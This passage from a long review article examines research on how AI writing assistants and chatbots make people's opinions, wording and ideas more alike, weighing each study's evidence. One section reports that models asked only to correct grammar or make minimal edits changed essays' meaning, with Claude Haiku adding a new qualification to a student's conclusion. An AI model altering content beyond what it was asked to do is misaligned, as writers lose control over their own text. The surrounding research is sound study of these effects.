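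Suggestions can also homogenize writing without changing the writers' opinions. In one example in Science News, a participant begins "In my view" and the assistant adds that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Without the assistant, three opponents of the death penalty might have cited wrongful convictions, the cost of appeals and their religion, respectively. If all three accept the constitutional argument instead, their essays give one reason rather than three, though their position is the same. A survey that measured only support for the death penalty would show no change.

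The opinion studies show that a shared assistant can shift many people's opinions in the same direction, which is one condition for homogenization. Agarwal and colleagues measured homogenization directly, but in descriptions of food and festivals and in requests for leave, where people were not defending a position. An experiment that measured both the average position and the variety of arguments on a political topic could show how often the two change together.

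### Would an ordinary assistant do the same?

In both opinion studies, the researchers told the models which side to take. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong manipulation to find out how language models could affect people's views. The results therefore don't show that the autocomplete in an ordinary email program changes anyone's politics.

This objection has much less force against the studies of wording, where the suggestions favoured some content without anyone having to add a bias. The photo captions became more predictable with a keyboard that suggested the most likely word. Agarwal and colleagues considered instructing GPT-4o to give American suggestions, but in a preliminary test it defaulted to Western ones with or without that instruction. In Arnold and colleagues' restaurant study, the suggested phrases leaned positive even though the training data contained equal numbers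 of good and bad reviews.

The evidence that ordinary models shift users' opinions is indirect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that separate studies have found politically biased viewpoints in text from language models. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman calls it very plausible that companies or others will build bias into AI tools on purpose. The first point shows that models can be biased without being prompted to be, but neither shows how much ordinary autocomplete changes its users' opinions.

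A problem in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment suggests that an ordinary assistant would have a smaller effect. At first they gave GPT-3 its hidden instruction only once, before the participant's text. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, its suggestions supported the participant's view instead. To keep GPT-3 on its assigned side, they had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even then, 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the assigned position, but only 62% of its suggestions did when it was completing a sentence the participant had begun. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it will often help people argue for what they already think.

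The other experiments also suggest that suggestions from ordinary models match the writer more closely once the models have enough context. The phrases suggested for restaurant reviews leaned most towards praise at the start of a sentence and were closer to the reviewer's tone in the middle. GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas at first but switched to Indian suggestions when the preceding text was about India. An ordinary model's biases should therefore matter most before a writer has committed to anything, and more for undecided people.

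None of these experiments compared an unbiased group, a group with an ordinary assistant and a group with a biased one on the same political question, so the size of an ordinary assistant's effect remains unknown. Even a small effect could matter if millions of people used the same model and it leaned the same way for all of them. But if its suggestions follow each person's own position, the model may leave their disagreements intact while making their sentences more alike. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, which would give such a model something to follow.

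## Logs and interviews on how writers handle suggestions

In the opinion experiments, attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Finished texts can't show how that happens, so some researchers have recorded people as they write and asked what they were thinking when each suggestion appeared.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with writing logs. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 and instructed to argue for one side suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Immediately after each session, an interviewer replayed it, pausing at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment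 on the same question, including 462 in which people wrote without suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues found three stages, which can repeat with every suggestion. The writer shifts attention to the suggestion, accepts it if they roughly agree, and then adapts it to their own voice and experience. The researchers call this reactive writing because people start by judging an idea on the screen instead of searching their memory for one.

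### Reading, accepting and adapting

Writers often pause to plan the next sentence, and the pause triggers a suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, described the result: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

In the logged sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had a suggestion on screen for about 110 of those seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimated from the pauses of people who wrote alone that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. The remaining time, mostly typing, was therefore about 139 seconds with an assistant and 197 without, a fall of about 30%, which is close to the share of text the assistant supplied. Longer pauses used up about two-thirds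 of that saving. Writers probably spent much of the extra pause time reading and judging suggestions, though they may also have been thinking about ideas the suggestions had given them.

Most of the people interviewed said they accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with. Some set a lower bar, close to satisficing. One of them kept suggestions that "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Others admired the prose, and one took the vocabulary as a sign of expertise. Trust could also build during a session. One person read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

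*Think Before You Accept* (2026) also suggests that people need less reason to accept an idea than to reject it. Writers had to give written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. For suggestions to add a data source to a proposal, 10 of the 22 reasons for accepting were vague endorsements. The reasons for rejecting were specific, most often that the source was off topic or incompatible with the proposal.

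A low bar for accepting suggestions matters because people agree with many more statements than they would think of on their own. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' study had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong" and ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment. Another already thought social media was harmful, but would probably have given a different reason without the suggestions. Replacing writers' own points with suggested ones can make essays more alike even when no one changes their position.

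People often edited suggestions after accepting them. One person deleted "overall" from the claim that "overall, social media is good for society", then used personal experience to explain how social media connects people. Another described the edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Such edits can keep the wording and details of essays different while their main points become more alike.

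People sometimes stayed on the suggested topic even when they disagreed with the suggestion. Two participants wanted to argue against suggestions they disliked, and one of them wrote negatively about the same topic.

### Suggested topics in the finished essays

To see whether the logs showed the same pattern, Bhat and colleagues used language models and manual checks to sort the text and suggestions into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text by people who used it. Text that these people wrote themselves on the topic made up 7.5%. Across all topics, each extra suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay and about 2 more words that the person had typed.

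Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic raised the odds of writing about it by a factor of 3.97. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If one person in five would write about privacy without a suggestion, the odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, or one person in two, so the chance rises by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 4. When Bhat and colleagues counted only text that people had typed themselves, the factor for the odds was 1.65. The table applies both factors to three hypothetical topics.

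| Chance of writing on the topic without a suggestion | Chance of any text on it after a suggestion | Chance of self-written text on it after a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 80% | 62% |

These factors describe a correlation, part of which probably comes from the writing influencing the suggestions. GPT-3 continued what the person had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness was likely to see suggestions about loneliness. The analysis added up each whole session, so this person counts as having seen a suggestion on the topic and written about it even if the writing came first. An opposite bias lowers the factor of 1.65, since someone who has accepted a sentence about loneliness has less need to write another.

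The comparison between groups is better evidence of cause and effect because people received their assistants at random. Those with the favourable assistant wrote proportionally more about global connections than people who wrote alone, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, but this comparison doesn't show how much any single suggestion contributed.

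Bhat and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of all the sentences on a two-dimensional map. Sentences by people who used one assistant clustered on one side and sentences by people who used the other clustered on the opposite side, while sentences by people who wrote alone spread over the whole map. The researchers conclude that people with an assistant covered a narrower set of topics, though the map shows this only among people who had the same assistant. Maps of this kind keep similar sentences together but distort larger distances, so they can't show how much narrower the set was. The experiment's design also caused some of the narrowing, because an assistant instructed to criticize social media is unlikely to mention its benefits.

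The group figures don't show whether each person's essay became narrower. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. For that person, the menu added topics, even if it added the same ones for everyone else.

### Writers who already have an idea

A suggestion's effect on content may depend on what the writer has in mind when it appears. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 students and recent graduates in India to watch and review two films, thinking aloud as they wrote. Participants wrote the first review without suggestions and the second with suggestions from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on either favourable or unfavourable film reviews.

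Writers who had no next point ready often took one from a suggestion, even when they rejected the opinion in it. One writer saw the phrase "but the writing is also pretty good", disagreed, and wrote that the writing was weird. Another had planned to introduce the plot before giving an opinion, but saw "this is one of the worst movies I have ever seen" and wrote in response that it was a pretty good movie. This writer realized only later that they had abandoned their plan. A log of accepted suggestions would not show that the suggestions influenced either review.

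The researchers saw no writer who already had an idea abandon it for a suggested one, although writers did give up their own wording. One writer had typed "warm and funny", noticed "heartwarming" in a suggestion, and changed the phrase to "funny and heartwarming". Two writers used the same phrase, "the acting was top-notch". Reviews written without suggestions had longer, more detailed sentences, but those reviews always came first and covered a different film, so suggestions may not explain the whole difference.

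This qualifies the account in *Reactive Writers*, where suggestions often arrived before people had fully formed an idea. The film reviewers saw suggestions even sooner, after a 0.3-second pause, and several complained of losing a half-formed thought. Having a fully formed idea seems to protect writers from changing their subject, but less from adopting the same stock phrases as other people.

New names show where an idea came from more clearly than broad topics do, because a writer is unlikely to have already planned the same character or place the model suggests. *CoAuthor* (2022) recorded people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, and 13% of the suggestions for stories contained a name that was new to the text. Writers reused 20% of the names that suggestions introduced later in their stories, and 14% in their essays.

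### When writers decline

The web game *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) reverses the usual incentive to accept suggestions by forbidding players to use them. In its story, an AI is trying to learn from what remains of human individuality. Players answer short prompts, such as describing the sky, while a small language model suggests the next word. Using that word triggers a visual penalty in easy mode, while in hard mode the game rejects it.

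Edwards and Togelius collected 214 responses from 74 players of a game that penalized accepting suggested words in every version. Players made no attempt to use a suggested word in 73.8% of the responses, and made more than one attempt in only 7.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that people use suggestions in commercial tools partly because those tools make accepting so easy. The results show that people can avoid suggestions when they have a reason to, but not what they would prefer without a penalty. Players also had few chances to accept a suggestion, because the largest group wrote only about nine words per response.

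Attempts were much more common when a prompt asked for an explanation (0.79 per response) than when it asked for something creative (0.12). Edwards and Togelius suggest that players trust a model more on questions that seem to have a correct answer. Another possible reason is that an explanation leaves fewer suitable words to choose from, so players may more often have typed a suggested word they already wanted. The game probably counted those cases as attempts too.

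In a survey of seven players, some said they had used synonyms or restructured a sentence to avoid a suggested word. Even the suggestions they rejected therefore affected their wording. Players who all avoid the same word move away from the model's phrasing, but they may still choose the same synonym.

People also decline most suggestions when there is no penalty. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about things they were grateful for. About half received inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not told to take a side. They accepted an average of 12% when writing a letter of thanks and 18% when writing a private reflection. Bui and colleagues note that people in *CoAuthor*, who received suggestions only when they asked for them, accepted 72%. People who ask for a suggestion are more likely to be short of an idea. Writers may decline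 many automatic suggestions because they have no use for one at that moment, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how much a suggestion matters when the writer is stuck.

### Why writers feel in control

Bhat and colleagues' participants felt in control because they could reject, edit or delete anything. One said they could not have been influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. Another noticed that they had moved away from their neutral starting position but was comfortable with that because they could always have taken it back. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) gave similar reasons for feeling that a text was their own, such as being free to accept or reject suggestions. Even heavy users of AI drafts in Jo and Raghavan's trials said the result was under their control.

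These people could refuse any suggestion, as they said, but they did not choose which ideas appeared on the screen, and refusing a suggestion does not bring the missing ideas to mind. Suppose a writer could have thought of six arguments but sees suggestions for two others. If both are reasonable, the writer can freely accept them and finish the essay without thinking of the six. Bhat and colleagues compare this with research on news media, which influence what people think about by choosing which issues to cover.

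Writers also cannot compare their essay with the one they would have written alone, so they judge their independence by the decisions they remember making. Researchers measure influence by comparing groups of essays. In interviews, people can report that a suggestion interrupted them or gave them an idea, but they may not notice an influence that fits their existing views. In the film-review study by Bhat and colleagues, most writers whose opinion matched the suggestions noticed no bias until the researchers pointed it out, and one thought the system was negative because it knew the film was bad.

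In Bui and colleagues' experiment, people with inline suggestions who accepted a larger share of them tended to report less ownership of the text (a correlation of −0.43) and less control over it (−0.24). Accepting more may have weakened these feelings, or people who cared less about the text may have accepted more. Either way, people seem to notice how much text they have taken from an assistant, but they could still overlook where their subject came from. One participant seldom took the suggested text but said that it "spurred my thought process".

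The rest of Bui and colleagues' participants received questions instead of text, such as one about how a friendship had affected a hobby. They reported more ownership of their writing than people with inline suggestions did. They wrote every word themselves, although a question like this also directs the writer to a subject.

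## Experiments with AI idea lists and co-writing assistants

A chatbot can offer ideas before a writer has a plot or an argument, while inline suggestions appear once the writing has started. The chatbot's ideas may therefore shape the whole text. Researchers have tested this by giving AI ideas to randomly chosen people and comparing their finished work with that of people who received none.

### One story idea or up to five

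Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, varied how many AI ideas writers could request. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to each write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. 95 wrote without AI ideas, 100 could click a button for one story idea, and 98 could click for up to five. Every click sent GPT-4 the same request for a three-sentence story summary on the writer's topic. Writers couldn't change the request or paste the idea into their story.

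Nearly nine in ten of the writers who had the button used it. Those allowed up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, and about a quarter requested all five. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which here meant how well a story suited young readers and how likely it was to become a published book. They gave these ratings without knowing which writers had seen AI ideas. The table compares each group with the people who wrote alone.

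| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories in the group | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +4.3 | +4.1 |

The two similarity figures are embedding similarities on a scale from 0 to 100. For the first, Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the other stories in its group. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases are larger than they look on a 100-point scale. The statistical test for the five-idea group implies a moderate increase of about 0.43 standard deviations. This average also combines sea, jungle and space adventures, so the score may miss some convergence among stories on the same topic.

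A longer menu improved the ratings but did little to increase collective diversity. The difference between 0.87 and 0.72 is well within the margin of error. In the formal models, giving each person a separate menu protects diversity only if the menus differ. Here the same model generated every idea separately from the same prompt, and audits have found that outputs generated this way are often close variants of each other.

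The last row of the table supports this explanation. For writers who requested several ideas, Doshi and Hauser measured how similar their stories were to the first idea. These stories were almost as similar to it as those by writers who could see only one idea. The writers may have fixed on the first idea, or the later ideas may have resembled it. Writers with the longer menu requested only two or three ideas on average, so the experiment also provides little evidence about what would happen if everyone read all five.

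The gains in quality went mostly to writers who had scored low on a test of naming ten unrelated words, while high scorers gained almost nothing. With up to five AI ideas, the low scorers' novelty ratings rose by 10.7%, which put them level with the high scorers.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the stories become more alike. But the writers rated their own stories no higher with AI ideas than without, so they would need readers' reactions to learn that the ideas had helped. The experiment also offered no bonus for originality, and Jo and Raghavan found that rewarding people for differing from their peers makes AI-assisted writing more varied.

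Each participant wrote only one story, so these data can't show whether AI ideas widen or narrow the range of one writer's work. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article co-written by Doshi and Hauser, also reports better individual work but lower collective diversity in several other contexts.

### Essays written with two kinds of model

GPT-4 had gone through post-training, which the audits link to repetitive answers. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested whether this training affects what people write. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. The experiment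 produced 300 essays, ten for each combination of topic and condition.

Writers pressed the tab key to open a menu of five possible continuations. They had to open it at least five times per essay but could reject all five suggestions. They accepted one about 70% of the time with both GPT-3 and InstructGPT. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in the essays written with it and InstructGPT 32%, so any extra convergence among the InstructGPT essays can't be due to heavier use.

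To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped in wording.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that are distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Five-word phrases that are distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

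The figures in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest figure at all four thresholds the researchers tried. Writing with InstructGPT significantly increased the overlap between essays compared with writing alone, but writing with GPT-3 did not.

Much of the difference came from the menus. InstructGPT's five continuations overlapped with one another by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's five, so InstructGPT's menu offered fewer real alternatives. This matches the loss of variety that Zhang and colleagues measured in poems after each stage of post-training, and shows that some of the loss reaches people's finished work.

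Overlap in key points was 8% higher with InstructGPT than without a model, which is a small effect. That effect is also less certain than the main significance test implies, because the test treats essays as independent even though each writer contributed about eight.

Padmakumar and He traced the convergence to text that came from the model. Key points that people typed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, and people's own phrases repeated about as often as when they wrote alone. These results may not conflict with Bhat and colleagues' finding that people write more of their own words on topics they have seen in suggestions. The key-point comparison rules out a large difference between the two models in their effect on self-written text, but both may have influenced what people typed. Counting repeated phrases could also miss such an influence, since two writers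 can take up the same suggested topic in different words.

### Brainstorming with a chatbot

Convergence was much more visible when people used a chatbot to invent something. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant had submitted one idea, with or without help from ChatGPT, for something such as a gift, a toy made from everyday objects or a new use for a household item.

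HR Dive reports that ChatGPT users produced narrower sets of ideas across five experiments. The researchers' most striking example is a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with other ideas. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reports that the ideas of people who worked without AI were all unique.

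The 94% figure is possible even if two ideas picked at random rarely overlap. An idea stops counting as unique if it matches even one other, so the share of unique ideas falls quickly as the group grows. If 100 people each submit an idea and any two ideas have an independent 3% chance of sharing a concept, only about 5% of the ideas will be unique. The figure also depends on how broadly the researchers define a concept. The repeated name is harder to explain away, because nothing about a brick and a fan requires those words.

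These people each used ChatGPT separately, and in Terwiesch and colleagues' later audit, ideas from separate sessions were much more alike than ideas from one long session. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. People who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts, so outside help doesn't always narrow a group's ideas.

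In a study of 36 people, *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short, often cryptic advice for artists. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards, although each person's own ideas were about equally alike with either tool.

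The card users all drew on the same deck, so sharing a source of inspiration was not enough to produce as much convergence as ChatGPT did. A likely reason is that a card gives only a hint, which each person has to connect to the problem, while a chatbot can supply a finished idea. The comparison doesn't show how either tool differs from working alone, so part of the gap could come from the deck making people's ideas more varied than usual.

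### An experiment in which AI ideas increased diversity

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect in an experiment with more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries. For each of five objects (a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle), participants saw a set of example ideas and then proposed one creative use. The examples included no AI ideas, a few or many. The AI ideas came from GPT-3.5, and the researchers labelled them as AI in only some conditions.

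When many of the examples came from AI, people's ideas differed more from one another, and diversity grew faster over the course of the experiment. Neither effect appeared when only a few examples came from AI. The individual ideas were no more creative in either case. The researchers measured diversity as the median embedding distance between participants' ideas. Experiments that found narrowing used similar measures, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the opposite result.

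The comparison group is a better explanation. Doshi and Hauser compared people who could see AI ideas with people who saw no ideas. In this experiment, people without AI ideas still saw the most recent answers from earlier participants in the same condition. Those examples influenced new answers, which then became examples themselves. If the last few people suggested making a tyre into a swing or a planter, the next person saw swings and planters. Groups that start this way can keep returning to the same few ideas. AI examples interrupt the cycle by bringing in ideas from outside the group. Even a repetitive model can widen a group's range if it repeats ideas that the group does not already favour, as the shared menu of rarer ideas did in the formal models.

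Participants also never wrote a prompt, and nobody told them to build on the examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure and compare it to coming across AI text online. The volunteers were unpaid, and many came from a newsletter for creative professionals or from online forums about writing and AI, so they may have been keener than paid participants to come up with their own ideas. However, they moved closer to the AI ideas for the harder objects when they knew the source. The researchers treat this finding as speculative because the study used only five objects.

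The result therefore applies best when people would otherwise copy each other, as in a meeting where everyone reads the ideas already on the whiteboard. It doesn't contradict the finding that people who would have worked alone become more alike when each consults a chatbot.

### Whether narrowing lasts after the AI is removed

If AI changes how people search for ideas, it could continue to affect their ideas after they stop using it. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) with 460 people, who had two minutes to list creative uses for each of three objects. One group worked alone. Another saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested for each object. A third saw seven strategies for finding uses, with no uses named. The strategies were based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as substituting or combining parts. Everyone then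 played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

The list of AI-suggested uses did not make ideas significantly more alike, either within one person's list or across people, even while it was on the screen. People seem to have taken little from it, since the AI's uses scored nearly half a point higher on a five-point originality scale than the ones people submitted after seeing them. The menus also varied. Each person saw seven uses drawn at random from a pool of twenty, so two people would have had only two or three in common on average. Doshi and Hauser's writers saw separate ideas too, but they saw them before inventing a whole plot, whereas participants here could list several uses without needing the menu.

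The strategies had a clearer effect. People who saw them produced lists whose items were more alike than those of people who worked alone. Their lists remained less varied once they stopped seeing the strategies, and their unaided ideas were less original. A strategy such as combining an object with something else applies to a table as well as to a shoe, whereas a suggested use for a tyre helps little with a bottle. This may be why the strategies carried over and the suggested uses did not.

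Kumar and colleagues also found that, once everyone was working without help, ideas were more alike across people who had seen strategies. The evidence for this collective effect is weaker. The effect did not appear while people were using the strategies, which is odd if it carried over from that stage. The group figures also come from 150 random samples of seven ideas per condition, and sampling the same participants repeatedly makes a difference look more certain than it is.

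In their meta-analysis, De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled the few studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had used AI. They call the evidence for a lasting effect preliminary in Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Kumar and colleagues' whole experiment took about 12 minutes, so it tests whether an effect survives a short break. It can't show what happens to someone who brainstorms with a chatbot every day for a year and then has to work without it.

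### Newer models as editors

The models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are no longer current, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. The cause may still exist, since Qiu and colleagues' audit found that small models released in 2026 repeat themselves more than earlier ones. People now also ask chatbots to revise drafts they have already written, which seems less likely to change their ideas.

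Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied both writing and revising. They first asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Of those 55, 12 refused to let it generate any of the essay, 16 used it lightly, and 27 relied on it heavily.

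On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest, while the light users' essays were spread among those of people who had no chatbot. Heavy users were also 68.9% more likely than people without a chatbot to stay neutral on the question. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them.

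The researchers attribute the neutral essays to heavy use, but the trial can't establish this. Access to a chatbot was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

More neutral essays would not necessarily mean less variety of opinion either. Suppose that, without a chatbot, 40% of essays answer yes, 40% answer no and 20% stay neutral, which gives an effective number of 2.8 positions. If the neutral share rises by 69% to about 34% and the rest split evenly between yes and no, the effective number rises to 3. The tight cluster on the map is better evidence of convergence, though it too depends on who chose to use the chatbot heavily.

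The second part of the study avoids self-selection by giving people and models the same drafts. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues then gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

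The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays a little, in various directions. All three models made larger changes, all in the same direction, towards a part of the map with no human essays. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. They still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, added that this would hold only until the country could introduce them efficiently and benefit from them.

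Like opinions, essays can shift in a common direction without becoming more similar. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the revised essays are less diverse, but they rely largely on two-dimensional maps, which can distort the distances between essays. The changes in wording are more persuasive evidence, because first-person remarks and anecdotes help distinguish one student's essay from another's.

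No writer reviewed these revisions, so they show what happens when someone accepts a whole revision unread. A careful writer could keep the corrected grammar and restore the original conclusion. Still, the revisions suggest that writing the first draft yourself doesn't guarantee a distinctive final text.

### Two pooled estimates

Two meta-analyses of experiments of this kind found that AI makes people's work more alike. Holzner and colleagues measured diversity and report an effect of −0.86, where the negative sign means that diversity fell. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, measured homogenization, so the small positive effect they report also means that diversity fell. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) puts that effect at 0.334.

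They differ in how large an effect they found. Suppose each piece of work is scored on how closely it resembles the others, and the scores follow a bell curve in both groups. If we pick one AI-assisted piece and one unaided piece at random, the AI-assisted piece will have the higher score 59% of the time with an effect of 0.334 and 73% of the time with an effect of 0.86, compared with 50% with no effect.

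The larger figure rests on far fewer studies. Only four of Holzner and colleagues' 28 studies contributed to it.

| Task | People | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories (Doshi and Hauser) | 293 | 2 |
| Research proposals | 310 | 1 |
| Business concepts | 355 | 2 |
| Short stories by people and by 60 models | 59 | 1 |
| Total | 1,017 | 6 |

De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 estimates from 19 studies. Their search covered work published between 2022 and early 2026, whereas Holzner and colleagues stopped theirs in May 2025.

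Study selection accounts for part of the gap. Holzner and colleagues searched for titles that combined a word such as "creativity" or "idea" with a term such as "AI" or "LLM". The search would have missed Padmakumar and He's paper, whose title has no word from the first group, and Meincke and colleagues' paper, whose title mentions ChatGPT but has no term from the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the largest to find an increase in diversity, is in the review, but only in the comparison of human and AI creativity and not in the diversity estimate.

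The study with 59 people also doesn't seem to belong with the experiments. It appears to compare stories written by people with stories written by models, as an audit does, and audits tend to show larger gaps than experiments in which people decide what to keep. Removing any one of the six estimates leaves an average between −0.66 and −0.95, so this study alone can't explain the whole difference.

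One of the six estimates is an outlier, and removing it shrinks the average effect to −0.66. Since all six have nearly equal weight, the outlier must be about −1.9. If we also add two effects of zero, one for Ashkinaze and colleagues and one for Kumar and colleagues' list of uses, the average shrinks to roughly −0.47. Dropping a result merely because it is extreme would be hard to justify, but the average changes too much under these adjustments to support a precise claim.

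The type of task probably matters too. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenization when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Half of Holzner and colleagues' estimates come from research proposals and business concepts, which resemble defined problems, and none comes from open-ended exercises. Doshi and Hauser's stories imply effects of only about 0.4 to 0.5, much closer to the smaller average.

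Differences in measures are a weaker explanation, because many of the estimates in both meta-analyses use embeddings. The unit that researchers score could still make a difference. Some compute a similarity for every pair of texts, while others compute one average per text, which varies less. Suppose AI raises similarity by 0.03. If the standard deviation is 0.10 across pairs but 0.05 across texts, the standardized effect is 0.3 when researchers score pairs and 0.6 when they score texts. This would explain part of the gap if de Rooij and Biskjaer's pool contains more estimates based on pairs.

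De Rooij and Biskjaer combined their estimates using a three-level model, which accounts for the fact that estimates from the same study tend to be similar. Holzner and colleagues treated their six estimates as independent, although the two from Doshi and Hauser share the same 95 unaided writers.

Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. Holzner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −1.33 to −0.40, which just excludes −0.33. Their method tends to make intervals too narrow when there are few studies. A standard adjustment for six estimates widens the interval to about −1.47 to −0.25, which includes −0.33. The estimate of −0.33 is the better guess at the average effect because it draws on many more studies and a wider range of tasks.

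Neither average reliably predicts a particular tool's effect. Holzner and colleagues' six results vary so much that, by the usual formula, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between about −2.5 and +0.8. That range includes both losses of diversity like the repeated Build-a-Breeze Castles and the increase that Ashkinaze and colleagues found.

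## Experiments that try to preserve diversity

Most participants in the co-writing experiments had little reason to write something different from everyone else, but Jo and Raghavan gave some people a reason in two preregistered trials. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, another 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the people in each trial had a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and had to send it at least one prompt. Jo and Raghavan also randomly assigned people either to a competition that gave bonuses only to the most original texts or to a scheme that gave a bonus to every text that met a standard of technical quality, such as clear organization.

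### Rewards for originality

Most people with the chatbot asked it for a complete draft (91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial). Many of the draft stories began with "I woke up in". On embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were. People therefore removed much of the repetition by editing and asking for changes.

Jo and Raghavan compared assisted and unaided texts on seven embedding measures, separately for each reward and trial. The assisted texts were still significantly more alike in 19 of the 28 tests, including 12 of the 14 with the quality reward and 7 of the 14 with the originality reward.

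In the pitch trial, the originality reward clearly made assisted texts more varied on six of the seven measures. In the story trial, most estimates were in the same direction, but none was significant. The story trial had half as many people, and an open-ended story may leave less variety for a reward to add. With one widely used embedding model, the chatbot raised the similarity of pitches by 0.117 under the quality reward and by 0.030 under the originality reward. The originality reward thus offset about 74% of the chatbot's effect, with a margin of error of 35 percentage points either way.

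The first drafts were about equally alike under both rewards, so the reward seems to have changed what people did with the drafts. In the story trial, the two groups' texts began to diverge only after about 12 minutes, when many people had moved from requesting drafts to editing. This fits Raghavan's model, in which competition makes answers more varied. But the groups differed in more than the quality being rewarded, since only one was competing for a limited number of bonuses.

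GPT-6 Luna rated the technical quality of the texts somewhat lower when people were rewarded for originality. Assisted pitches with the same quality score were still more varied under the originality reward, so weaker writing does not fully explain the added variety. People with this reward spent up to 50% longer writing prompts in the story trial, but hardly any longer in the pitch trial.

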